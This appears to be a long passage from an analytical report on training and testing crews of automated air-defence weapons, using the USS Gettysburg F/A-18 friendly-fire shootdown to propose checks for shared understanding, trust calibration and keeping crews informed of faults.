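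**5. The commander's session.** The commander gives orders to a crew in the simulator and predicts how the gun will respond to each one. On the first run, the crew carry out the orders exactly and everyone watches the result. The instructor changes the operating mode between orders without telling the commander. At least one order should be to "get ready", because an order meant only as preparation led to the F/A-18 shootdown. On the second run, the crew practise telling the commander what an order will do before they carry it out.

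Half a day of training is enough for one weapon, but a commander with 12 kinds would need six days, and the next commander would need the same training. Senior officers may send a deputy or have their staff tell them the answers beforehand. A small audience makes it easier for them to risk a wrong answer. Headquarters staff who pass on orders should also attend, because they may choose the wording of those orders.

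For a drone that flies beyond radio range, the third step has to change because the crew cannot correct a fault after launch. The instructor can instead put the fault in the information the crew receives beforehand, such as an outdated map or a missing software notice, and see whether they still launch. Armies that rely on short-service conscripts will have less time for this training, so they could give everyone the first lesson and reserve the longer simulator training for soldiers who stay.

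### Whether a specialist handler helps

A force that cannot train everyone thoroughly might give each unit a specialist handler, as Roff and Danks suggest. Patriot's warrant officers are a rough precedent. The trainers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed were mostly warrant officers and averaged 13 years' experience with the system, compared with 2.9 years for the operators. Such experienced people often coach others informally, and the researchers wanted better training partly to make up for losing them.

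The US Army is moving towards generalists. It has created a job that combines Patriot and THAAD skills, according to Army Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026). THAAD intercepts missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot. An official told Task & Purpose that the new soldiers would be more like a "Swiss Army knife" than specialists in one system. The Army is keeping its Patriot specialists, but in smaller numbers. Generalists may better understand how the two systems work together, but they will have more to learn and less time to practise on each.

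A handler cannot replace a trained crew, if only because nobody is always on duty. One who works 12 hours a day, six days a week, is present for

72 / 168 ≈ 43 per cent of the time.

During the other 57 per cent, the crew have to manage alone. They may manage less well if they are used to asking the handler, much as pilots can lose skills by relying on an autopilot. There seems to be no public measurement of how often this happens in weapon crews. A good handler could also improve the crew's skills, because they can learn from the handler every day.

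Which of these happens probably depends on what the unit asks the handler to do. If the handler makes every difficult decision, the crew get no practice at making them. The handler can coach the crew instead by asking them to decide first and then explaining what they missed. The unit should also run some exercises without the handler. If the crew do much worse in these, the handler should make fewer decisions for them and spend more time teaching.

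## Testing whether the understanding is shared

A crew can complete all its training and still disagree with headquarters about what the gun will do. Asking both whether they understand each other is a poor test, because people feel just as sure of a false belief they share as of a true one. *Battle Command Teams' Workload*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on command teams at Fort Knox, found that objective measures of how well the teams' mental models matched were low compared with more subjective measures of workload and understanding. The objective measures did not improve as the experiment went on.

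### Questioning each role separately

A better test is to give everyone the same situations and ask what the gun will do. Each situation should state the operating mode, the tracks on the display and any order. For example: "The gun is in automatic mode with a hostile track on the display, but its safety lock is on. Headquarters says 'get ready', and the crew release the lock. Will the gun fire?" People should answer alone and in writing, because a sergeant who hears the colonel's answer may repeat it.

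*Evaluating shared mental model measures* distinguishes mental models of a task, including its procedures and equipment, from mental models of the people doing it and how they work together. A test for a weapon crew needs questions about both, such as whether the drone squadron can order the gun to stop.

Someone also has to establish the right answers, preferably by running each situation on the gun or on a simulator with the same software, because the manual may be out of date. Any situation that nobody has ever tried should be left out of the score and added to the testers' list of work.

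Suppose the crew and the headquarters staff each give agreed answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. Each group gets 16 right, which would be a pass on many courses, but they do not get the same 16 right:

| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew right** | 13 | 3 |
| **Crew wrong** | 3 | 1 |

They agree on 14 questions: the 13 that both got right and the one that both got wrong. That is 70 per cent, but some of the agreement could be luck. If each group says yes half the time, they would both say yes by chance on a quarter of the questions and both say no on another quarter, so luck alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they have covered:

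(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) cites a convention that values above 0.80 are high. Researchers use this convention to check whether two people have classified data consistently, so it is not a safety standard. Here a kappa of 0.80 would require agreement on 18 of the 20 questions, and the two disagreements might be about who can stop the gun.

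Twenty questions also give a very rough estimate. The usual approximation for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / (20 × 0.50²)) ≈ 0.40,

so the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.80. It would take 80 questions to halve the margin.

The two groups could have reached this level of agreement without ever discussing the gun with each other. If they had studied it separately and each been right 80 per cent of the time, they would on average both be right on 12.8 questions out of 20 and both wrong on 0.8, which is almost the same as the actual result. The six disagreements are more useful than the kappa, because in each of them one group is certainly wrong and the two can find out which before they deploy.

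After answering, the staff should also predict the crew's answers, and the crew the staff's. This will reveal disagreements that neither group suspects.

### Agreement without accuracy

Comparing answers cannot reveal the question that both groups got wrong. Suppose they now train together, and afterwards get the same 16 questions right:

| | Before joint training | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
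| Right answers in each group | 16 | 16 |
| Questions on which they agree | 14 | 20 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Mistakes they share | 1 | 4 |

Neither group knows any more about the gun after the training, and they now share four mistakes instead of one. If both groups wrongly believe that the gun ignores friendly drones with broken transmitters, headquarters will not send a warning and the crew will not watch for these drones. A commander who saw only the kappa would think the training had been a complete success. Testers should therefore report accuracy and agreement separately, and list every shared mistake.

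The accuracy of the commander's understanding matters most. In a study of linked teams, Murase (2014) found that leaders with accurate mental models passed them on to their followers by communicating strategy, which helped the teams coordinate. A leader's mistakes may spread in the same way, so the commander should take the test before briefing anyone else.

### Measuring reliance

People do not always act on what they know, so testers also have to watch the crew at work. Suppose the gun classifies 200 tracks in a simulator and gets 10 wrong. The crew correct four of these errors but wrongly override six good decisions, which leaves

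10 − 4 + 6 = 12 errors.

The gun would have made only 10 errors on its own. But the count alone does not show whether the crew helped, because some errors are far worse than others. The four corrections may have saved friendly aircraft, while the six bad overrides let through hostile drones that another weapon could still stop. In that case, if shooting down a friendly aircraft is *k* times as bad as missing a drone, the crew did more good than harm when 4*k* > 6, or *k* > 1.5. Most commanders would set *k* far higher. If the six bad overrides instead made the gun fire at friendly aircraft it had left alone, the crew put friendly forces in danger. The force should agree on how to weight the errors before the test, or people may choose weights that make the result look better.

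Two rates describe the crew's performance better than the total does. The crew corrected 4 of the 10 errors (40 per cent) and wrongly overrode 6 of the 190 good decisions (about 3 per cent). With only ten errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first rate runs from about 12 to 74 per cent, so one session cannot distinguish a vigilant crew from a careless one.

To find out whether the crew's trust is calibrated, which neither rate shows, testers have to compare situations in which the gun is more and less reliable. Suppose the gun makes one error in 100 tracks in the desert and nine in 100 at the new base. A crew that overrides it once in the desert and nine times at the base is adjusting to its reliability, while a crew that overrides it five times in each place is not. A crew can't override a drone once it is beyond radio range, so for these drones testers should record when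 the crew refuses to launch.

### Asking soldiers whether they trust the weapon

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes three ways to measure trust: surveys, behaviour such as taking a machine's advice, and physical signs such as brain activity or facial expressions. It cites a review that found an "urgent need" to deal with differences between the measures researchers use.

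A force also should not judge an allied crew's score by its own soldiers' average, because attitudes to AI and robots differ between countries. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. Yet in a study of negative attitudes towards robots, Americans had the most positive views.

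Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that general questionnaires miss what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle. Most of the data behind those questionnaires came from civilians or from young military personnel with little operational experience. The researchers' laboratory, part of the US Army's Armaments Center, is developing measures of trust in armed drones and four-legged robots. It collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop war game to live firing.

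Soldiers taking its draft survey compared the machine with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as staying hidden, covering a flank and avoiding friendly fire. The researchers then used factor analysis to find groups of questions that people answered in related ways. Three of the four groups made sense: how well the device works and follows the plan, how dangerous or negligent it seems, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that counted negatively. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", perhaps partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once. Lushenko's survey of officers had a similar weakness, since its trust scores seemed to include moral approval.

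The laboratory also observed what soldiers did. Researchers spent a month with them, from before their training until after mock battles, fitting both commanders and operators with audio recorders and operators with body cameras too. The recordings could show whether an operator who gives the drone the highest rating still checks its route by hand. At one live-fire event, 18 soldiers used a drone in three groups, and its performance varied between groups. This design can show whether trust changes with performance. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The researchers were still analysing their data when they published, so for now the study is more useful for its methods than its results.

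Trust can also recover when the machine has not improved. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describe experiments in a virtual world, where a robot made mistakes while guiding people to a meeting room and later offered to lead them out in an emergency. An explanation or apology straight after the mistakes had no effect on trust. The same words restored trust completely when they came just before people decided whether to follow the robot. A gun crew's high trust score might reflect a well-timed reassurance from the contractor's technician.

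A questionnaire is therefore most useful for measuring changes in trust. The crew can fill it in before and after they see the gun fail in a particular situation. If their trust is calibrated, it should fall for that situation and stay about the same for others.

### Checks that link designer, tester and user

Lyons and colleagues also propose that a system's designer, testers and users each check the same aspects of it from their own position. The table summarizes their recommendations.

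| Aspect | Designer | Tester | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Can trace goal-seeking behaviour to the code | Checks in many contexts that the system keeps to its purpose | Finds that the design suits its intended use |
| Surroundings | Checks that sensors are accurate across a sample of the specified conditions | Can trace changes in sensor data to real changes | Knows how conditions alter what the system can do |
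| Task | Can trace behaviour to the code | Checks performance in varied scenarios | Can anticipate the next action |
| Reasoning | Can trace the logic to the code | Checks that behaviour fits the programmed principles | Understands why the system makes errors |
| Teamwork | Can trace handovers between human and machine to sensor data | Checks that handovers come at sensible moments | Learns from the system when it is safe to take over |

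The checks are most useful when the designer, the tester and the crew all apply them to the same situation, because the pattern of failures then points to the cause. For the friendly drone with a broken transmitter, the designer should be able to find the rule that treats a missing signal as hostile, the tester should see the gun follow that rule, and the crew should predict the result. If only the crew fail, they need better training. If the crew's prediction matches the designer's rule but the tester sees the gun do something else, the software has a fault or the designer has misunderstood it.

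Lyons and colleagues propose this approach but report no trial of it. The designer's checks also assume that someone can trace behaviour to code. This is very hard for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training on examples. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are among the most promising and the least understandable. The buyer of a weapon that uses a neural network has to rely more on the testers. The table also has no columns for the commander or neighbouring units, so a force would have to add them.

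### What studies of other teams show

Research on teams in general supports the effort to build shared understanding, though not strongly. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) combined 107 studies of 7,778 teams. Team cognition, which includes both shared mental models and knowledge of which colleague knows what, had a correlation of 0.35 with performance after correction for unreliable measurements (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). An earlier analysis with fewer than half as many teams, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, found a correlation of 0.38.

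If both qualities follow a bell curve, the chance that a team with above-average cognition also performs above average is

0.5 + arcsin(0.35) / π ≈ 61 per cent,

compared with 50 per cent if they were unrelated. The relationship varied between kinds of team:

| Kind of team | Studies | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Depends heavily on outsiders | 17 | 0.41 |
| Works fairly independently | 66 | 0.32 |
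| Has a clear formal leader | 13 | 0.28 |
| Largely manages itself | 74 | 0.35 |
| Works in one place | 62 | 0.35 |
| Geographically dispersed | 3 | 0.27 |

A gun crew depends on outsiders such as the drone squadron, but it also has a formal leader and a distant headquarters, so the table gives no clear prediction for it. Niler and colleagues expected shared understanding to matter more in dispersed teams but found the opposite, based on only three studies. The difference between teams with and without a formal leader disappeared once they allowed for how each study measured cognition.

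In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus looked only at how similar team members' mental models were. Similarity correlated at 0.33 with performance, across 19 studies and 1,363 teams, and at 0.22 with teamwork such as planning, coordination and backing each other up. Methods that recorded how people connect the parts of a task predicted both performance and teamwork, while questionnaires and rating scales predicted only performance. Testers could therefore add to the yes-or-no questions an exercise in which each person puts in order the steps between a track appearing and the weapon firing.

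These correlations do not prove that similar mental models cause success, since teams that do well may come to think alike. The analysis of similarity also left out studies that measured only accuracy, so some of its teams may have agreed on something false. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) examined both similarity and accuracy in 71 teams, which is a better design for weapon crews.

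The biggest gap is in what counts as performance. Niler and colleagues mention the number of targets a team eliminated as one measure, but a crew could score well on that and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. So although the meta-analyses suggest that shared understanding helps teams reach their goals, they don't show how much it reduces friendly fire.

### Evidence that should stop a deployment

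A test is of little use if no result would delay the deployment. The force should write down the disqualifying results beforehand, because a unit that is due to leave on Friday will find reasons to excuse a bad score on Thursday. Any of the following should be enough:

- The crew and the people who give them orders disagree about what an order will do in the planned mode, or about who can stop the weapon.
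- Everyone gives the same wrong answer to a question about friendly forces or civilians.
- Testers have not tried the weapon in the conditions at the planned site.
- The crew rely on the weapon just as much where it is unreliable as where it is reliable.
- The crew need a classified fact to use the weapon safely, and nobody has given them an operating limit to use in its place.

These criteria follow from the accidents and measures above, but nobody appears to have tested them as a set. A high average score should not make up for failing any one of them, because someone who answers nineteen of twenty questions correctly may still not know how to stop the gun.

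Even a perfect score on 20 questions is weak evidence. If testers picked the situations at random, a crew that gets all 20 right could still be wrong in as many as

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14 per cent

of all such situations, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reducing that to 1 per cent would take about 300 questions without a mistake. Testers seldom have time for 300, so they should choose the most dangerous situations instead of a random sample.

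A crew that fails the test could still deploy the gun in approval mode, or spend an afternoon on the points they got wrong and then answer new questions about them. If only automatic mode can protect a base under missile attack, waiting may be more dangerous than deploying with a crew that failed. In that case, the commander should sign a statement accepting the risk, with the crew's wrong answers attached.

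### Certification before the contract

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed moving some of this scrutiny much earlier. Congress would require military AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would need a model card listing gaps in the training data, the conditions in which testing had shown it to work, its known failures and the uses for which it is not certified. ARI argues that design decisions largely determine whether people can supervise a system, and are hard to change once troops have it.

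The proposal would give programme managers, crews and Congress the same description of a system's limits, and give testers a starting point for their list of right answers. ARI addresses the objection that companies could use certification to dictate policy or restrict commanders, replying that the purpose is only to establish what a system can and cannot do. There seems to be no detailed published critique of the proposal, but it has other problems.

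The most practical objection is that a company may need classified information about enemy jammers to test its product properly, and may not get access until it has a contract. Small companies may also be unable to afford the tests. Certification would take time when the Pentagon wants to adopt AI at "wartime speed", and a software update could make the card wrong soon after the award. The government would probably classify part of the list of failures, so some crews could not read it. A company that writes its own card has a reason to understate failures. It may also be hard to set a meaningful standard for explainability without excluding most neural networks.

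Certification also cannot test shared understanding, because before the contract there is usually no site and no crew or commander to question. The card would not be enough to create that understanding either, since reading about an AI teammate did not significantly raise scores in the experiment by Bowers and colleagues.

Most of these objections are about timing, so the Pentagon could split the process. Before the award, independent testers would check the company's claims with unclassified data and publish a short card. After the award, they would add the classified tests and write operating limits that crews could read. The final payment could depend on whether a real crew and its headquarters, questioned separately, can predict what the weapon will do.

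## Keeping the understanding current during operations

A crew and its headquarters can both predict correctly what the gun will do, and be wrong a week later because someone has changed the operating mode, installed new software or moved the drone corridor without telling them. Suppose that 30 such changes happen in a month, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the crew. If nobody follows up the missed ones, the chance that the crew has heard about all of them is

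0.95³⁰ ≈ 21 per cent.

In December 2024, several missed changes in one evening led a US Navy cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, to shoot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both people aboard ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second jet and narrowly missed. A year later the Navy released a heavily redacted investigation. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion among the ships and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors who see a mistake speak up, and insist if nobody responds.

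### The night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air and missile defence for the strike group, the ships accompanying the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. It had the latest version of the Aegis combat system, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), but its crew had little recent practice with the group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had operated with the others on only 7 of the previous 45 days. A joint exercise had shrunk from ten planned days to two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

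On 21 December the group launched its first attack on the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that had been firing at ships in the Red Sea. The *Gettysburg* took no part in the planning. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, notes in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that the ship's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets over to each other. The sailors on watch in the combat information centre did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

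The situation then changed repeatedly. Air Force Times reported that the cruiser was without Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to exchange positions and identities, from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. universal time. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defence. The cruiser's captain told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

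As the last jets came back, a new watch took over in the combat information centre. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shooting. A radar plane overhead also had equipment trouble. Two returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the watch took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. At 11:24 p.m. the crew announced that they were engaging the first and fired. About 40 seconds later they fired at the second.

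| What the watch believed | What was true | Who was in a position to know |
|---|---|---|
| The identification equipment was working | It had failed five times in five hours | Operators who had reset it |
| All friendly aircraft had landed | Fighters, tankers and a radar plane were still flying | The carrier |
| The first track was a cruise missile | It was a jet descending to land | The carrier's approach controllers, whom the jet's crew had contacted |

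Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." On the carrier, the battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Only an order within 40 seconds could have prevented the second launch, though the cruiser's crew might still have been able to abort that missile afterwards. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. AP reports instead that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

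### Equipment, information and judgement

Several machines were faulty, and in the week before the shootdown the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 identification faults a day. Some made the display show old replies, and others kept it from showing an aircraft's encrypted reply at all. A senior officer told reporters that the identification problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers.

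Such a fault changes what a blank on the screen means. Suppose that eight in ten aircraft approaching the ship are friendly, and that hostile ones never send the right reply. If the equipment misses 1 per cent of friendly replies, the chance that a silent track is hostile is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 96 per cent.

If a fault hides half the friendly replies, the chance falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33 per cent.

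A crew unaware of the fault will therefore be almost certain that a track is hostile when it is more likely friendly.

The second problem was that people did not pass on what they knew. Several sailors told investigators that the identification equipment often failed, but according to The Washington Times (2025), the new watch did not know that it was malfunctioning that night. Nobody had reported the last five failures up the chain of command. The strike group's standing orders stated that the commander expected every American ship to have fully working identification equipment, and the staff did not know that the *Gettysburg* fell short. The expectation may have done harm, because people can easily mistake an order to keep equipment working for a report that it works.

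Part of the Navy knew of wider problems. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that let the cruiser work with other units. This information did not reach the people making the decision.

The captain's judgement was the third problem. Investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", because other information available on the ship pointed to friendly aircraft. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, his team could not help him regain it, and people at several levels could have prevented the shot. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and lack of practice.

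Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy published its findings, puts more of the blame on software. Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, based it on unnamed sources. He writes that faults in newly delivered software held up three kinds of message that could have identified the jet, and that nobody had told the crew about these faults. He also writes that the ship's missile system will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid friendly reply. If so, a working identification system would probably have prevented the accident whatever the captain believed. The public version of the Navy's findings supports the existence of software faults but leaves open whether anyone had warned the crew.

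Of the three problems, the missing information would have been the easiest to fix that night. Correcting the software took months, and the captain had little time to question what he saw. Someone could have told the new watch in one sentence that a missing reply proved nothing. The warning might not have been enough, because the crew had been dealing with 11 faults a day and may have stopped paying attention to them.

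Published accounts say a captain decided to fire, so the case is evidence about supervision and shared information more than about autonomous engagement. The same faults would be more dangerous in an automatic mode, because the weapon would treat a silent track as hostile with no one to question it. The problem also extends beyond American forces. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone and missed because of a technical malfunction.

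### One track number, two aircraft

An outdated label can mislead a crew even when all the equipment works. In one reconstruction of the *Vincennes* shootdown, the Iranian airliner's old track number had been reassigned to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the airliner was track 12 and became track 31. The captain asks, "What is 12 doing?" An operator looks up track 12, which is now the Navy aircraft, and correctly replies, "Descending." The captain thinks the answer is about the airliner, which is climbing, so he now has apparent evidence that an aircraft is diving towards his ship.

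An ordinary read-back would not catch this mistake. The operator could repeat "12, descending" without either person realising that they mean different aircraft. The captain needs to identify the aircraft by more than its number, for example by adding its position: "What is 12 doing, the one 20 miles to the north?" The operator would then find that track 12 is somewhere else. Designers can help by displaying "31, formerly 12" for a few minutes after the number changes, and by not reusing a number while anyone is deciding whether to fire at the aircraft that had it.

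This reconstruction is disputed. If the operators instead misread the airliner's distance as its altitude, the track number did not matter. Asking for a position would not have helped in that case, but asking for the altitude twice, ten seconds apart, might have. A crew can do both checks in about 15 seconds, so it does not need to know which explanation is right.

Something similar may have happened on the *Gettysburg*. According to Eyer, at least one operator received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the crew reduced the radar's coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked the jet up again, someone identified it as a hostile missile. If an identification disappears with the track, the crew has to identify the aircraft again, and a crew that does not know this may treat the returning aircraft as a new arrival. Before reducing coverage, the watch could write down which friendly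 aircraft will drop off the radar and where they should reappear.

### Six working procedures

The procedures below follow from these accidents. The times are rough estimates for planning, since nobody appears to have published measurements.

| Procedure | Time in quiet conditions | During an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Announce each mode change and have others read it back | 15 seconds | Change the mode, announce it at once and leave out the read-back |
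| Use orders that have the same effect in every mode | None when giving the order; about two hours of checks beforehand | Always possible |
| Report a degraded sensor to everyone who relies on it | 30 seconds | Give the consequence in one sentence and the details later |
| Explain each software change | 15 minutes for each watch | Postpone the change unless it corrects a dangerous fault |
| Re-integrate a returning unit | One to three days | Give the unit a narrower task until there is time |
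| Let junior people stop an engagement | 10 seconds for each stop | Suspend the rule for threats that arrive too fast |

A mode announcement should include what the weapon will now do. The crew of the air-base gun might say, "Gun in automatic. It will fire at any fast, low, inbound track without a friendly signal." The drone squadron should reply with what it will do, such as keeping two drones with broken transmitters outside the area.

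In April 2025, the *Truman* made an unannounced sharp turn to avoid a missile while sailors in the hangar were moving an F/A-18 they had just untied. The jet rolled into the sea. Brake failure was the primary cause, but investigators thought a warning would probably have kept the jet tied down, and the Navy has changed the procedure, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. A loudspeaker warning takes a few seconds, so even a ship under attack can usually give one, though it cannot wait for every compartment to acknowledge.

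Crews need fewer announcements when each order has the same effect in every mode. "Prepare" should never cause a launch, as the Patriot "ready" order did, and "hold fire" should always prevent one. A crew can check this by trying every order in every mode on a simulator. Ten orders and four modes give 40 combinations, which take two hours at three minutes each. If an order's effect varies between modes, the force can replace it with two orders or have the software ask for confirmation. Changing the software could take months, but the crew can stop using the ambiguous word the same day.

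Reporting a sensor fault takes little time but a good deal of attention. At 11 faults a day and 30 seconds each, the *Gettysburg*'s crew would have spent

11 × 30 = 330 seconds, or five and a half minutes a day.

By the third day, many listeners would have stopped paying attention. An intermittent fault is better reported once, as a lasting condition, with an explanation of what it means for operators: "Until further notice, a missing reply does not mean that a track is hostile. Ask the carrier before firing." The warning should stay on every display that shows the affected information, and only the people who repaired the equipment should be able to remove it.

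The report also has to survive a change of shift. The outgoing watch can stay for 15 minutes to explain what is broken and which friendly aircraft are still out. With 20 people and three changes a day, this costs

20 × 0.25 × 3 = 15 person-hours a day.

A unit should avoid changing the watch while friendly aircraft are returning. During a raid, the people who know the situation may have to stay on watch, but not indefinitely, because investigators thought fatigue may have contributed to the *Gettysburg* shootdown.

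Some people who rely on warnings never see the screens. The crew of the helicopter approaching the *Gettysburg* had no notice of the launch, and the flash of the first missile overwhelmed their night-vision goggles. The warning "Missile launch, stay clear" would have been enough for the pilots, who did not need to know anything about the track.

Software changes cannot always wait for a quiet period. Eckstein (2024) reported in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had already sent updates to destroyers fighting in the Red Sea. Crews need to know how each new version behaves differently, which a list of altered components will not tell them. Eyer gives an example from the *Gettysburg*, where an operator apparently recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported it by pressing a button, but the computer held up the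 message. Eyer writes that the Navy's engineers had known about this kind of problem since 2021. A useful briefing would have told operators that reports sent by button might not arrive, so they should also say them aloud.

Engineers should tell crews about any fault that could change someone's decision to fire, such as one that hides friendly aircraft. They can reasonably leave out the rest, such as a menu that is slow to open. Most faults are minor, some are obscure, and a crew that receives a list of 200 will not remember the three that matter. If the engineers are unsure whether to report a fault, they can describe the symptom to a crew member and ask what the crew would do about it.

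A returning unit has missed all the changes made in its absence, and the rest of the group has missed the changes made on the returning unit. The *Gettysburg* had about three days in the Red Sea before the shootdown. On the first day, the two staffs could have compared their plans and lists of faulty equipment. On the second, the carrier's jets could have flown a practice return while the cruiser's watch identified them, once with the identification equipment switched off. On the third, they could have practised ceasing fire. If a raid makes this impossible, the commander can leave another ship in charge of air defence or require the returning ship to confirm each target with the carrier. Both measures weaken or slow the defence, and a group with few ships may have no good substitute for the returning ship.

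Shukla argues for tighter central control whenever important equipment is faulty. The strike group used "command by negation", in which subordinates act within the commander's intent unless a superior countermands them. This works only if the superior can see what is happening and reacts in time. Shukla is right that this arrangement was poorly suited to the group's faulty equipment. But central control would have moved decisions to the carrier, whose staff took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. It would have needed practice too, and it would have added a radio call to every engagement of a real missile.

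### Letting junior people stop a shot

According to Task & Purpose, investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident, but did not speak up forcefully to stop it. Some may have tried. Eyer writes that a woman on the carrier announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but was not persistent or forceful enough to get through the noise.

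Permission to speak up is of little use if the captain discourages people from doing so. An excerpt from the U.S. Pacific Fleet investigation into the 2017 grounding of the cruiser *Antietam* describes a captain, frustrated by a delay, whose manner discouraged the crew from passing on critical information. He had also switched off a communication channel between the bridge and the combat information centre. A sailor in that position has to judge, usually with incomplete information, whether the danger is serious enough to risk angering the captain.

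A firmer rule would let anyone on the channel stop an engagement with one agreed word, without first persuading a superior. The weapon would hold fire, the person would have a few seconds to give the reason, and only the captain could resume the engagement. The force should also promise not to punish honest mistakes, since someone who expects a reprimand for a needless stop will wait to be sure.

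Needless stops have a cost. Suppose that 20 people are listening and each wrongly stops 1 in 200 engagements, independently of the others. The proportion of engagements that at least one person stops without good reason is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 3 kilometres during a ten-second stop. If the crew first saw it 30 kilometres away, they have 90 of the original 100 seconds left. They can then accept a stop, especially if other weapons can still engage the missile. A ballistic missile flying at 1.5 kilometres a second would cover 15 kilometres in the same ten seconds.

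Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. The commander should therefore specify in advance which threats are exempt from the rule, such as a fast missile within a certain distance. Deciding this during the attack would use up the time the exception is supposed to save. It would also tempt a hurried commander to suspend the rule whenever somebody objected.

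If a gun fires four seconds after a track appears, even a well-trained sergeant may not stop a particular shot in time. Junior people would need the power to switch the gun from automatic to approval mode earlier, for example when they learn that friendly drones are returning. For a drone that flies beyond radio range, they would need the power to delay its launch. The crew has to make these decisions before anyone has seen a mistake, so they must be able to act on a doubtful report or an outdated map alone.

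### Learning after an accident

TWZ reports that the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and began 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the Navy also created an Office of Warfighting Advantage to put lessons from accidents into later training. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

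These are signs of effort, but they do not yet show that another crew would hold its fire. *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026) describes a ten-year high in serious accidents involving Navy aircraft and ships. The total includes many kinds of accident, so it cannot show whether the *Gettysburg* repairs worked, but it gives the Navy little reason to assume that lessons spread on their own.

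Nearby units need some of the lessons long before an investigation ends. Breaking Defense reported in January 2025 that the Navy had opened three inquiries immediately after the shootdown, but the public report came out almost a year after it. Some of the aircrew described the accident to squadron mates, and a third party posted their accounts on social media. Investigators attributed the unauthorised disclosures to frustration that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone accountable. Within a day or two, the Navy could have sent every ship a one-page warning listing the symptoms to be wary of, without assigning blame.

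Blame can make it harder to keep the understanding current. The Navy replaced the *Gettysburg*'s captain in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has withheld the names of those it disciplined and the penalties. Eyer warns that singling out one captain lets everyone else who contributed carry on as before. The investigation found fault beyond the captain, but so much of it is blacked out that outsiders cannot tell whether the consequences were equally broad. Sailors elsewhere may judge from this how safe it is to report a fault.

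An accident can also make people too cautious. Shukla reports that the group sharply reduced its flying afterwards and adopted more restrictive air defence procedures. That was sensible while nobody knew which equipment to trust, but an enemy could exploit a group that flies less and hesitates to shoot. Each temporary restriction should have an expiry date and a named person who decides whether to renew it. Otherwise crews will keep following rules written for a fault that engineers have already corrected, and their understanding will be out of date again.

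The Navy could test its repairs by recreating the evening of 21 December in a simulator, with the original faults and a crew that has not studied the case. It could then repeat the exercise with the corrected software and a different hidden fault, because many crews will have learned by now to doubt the identification equipment.
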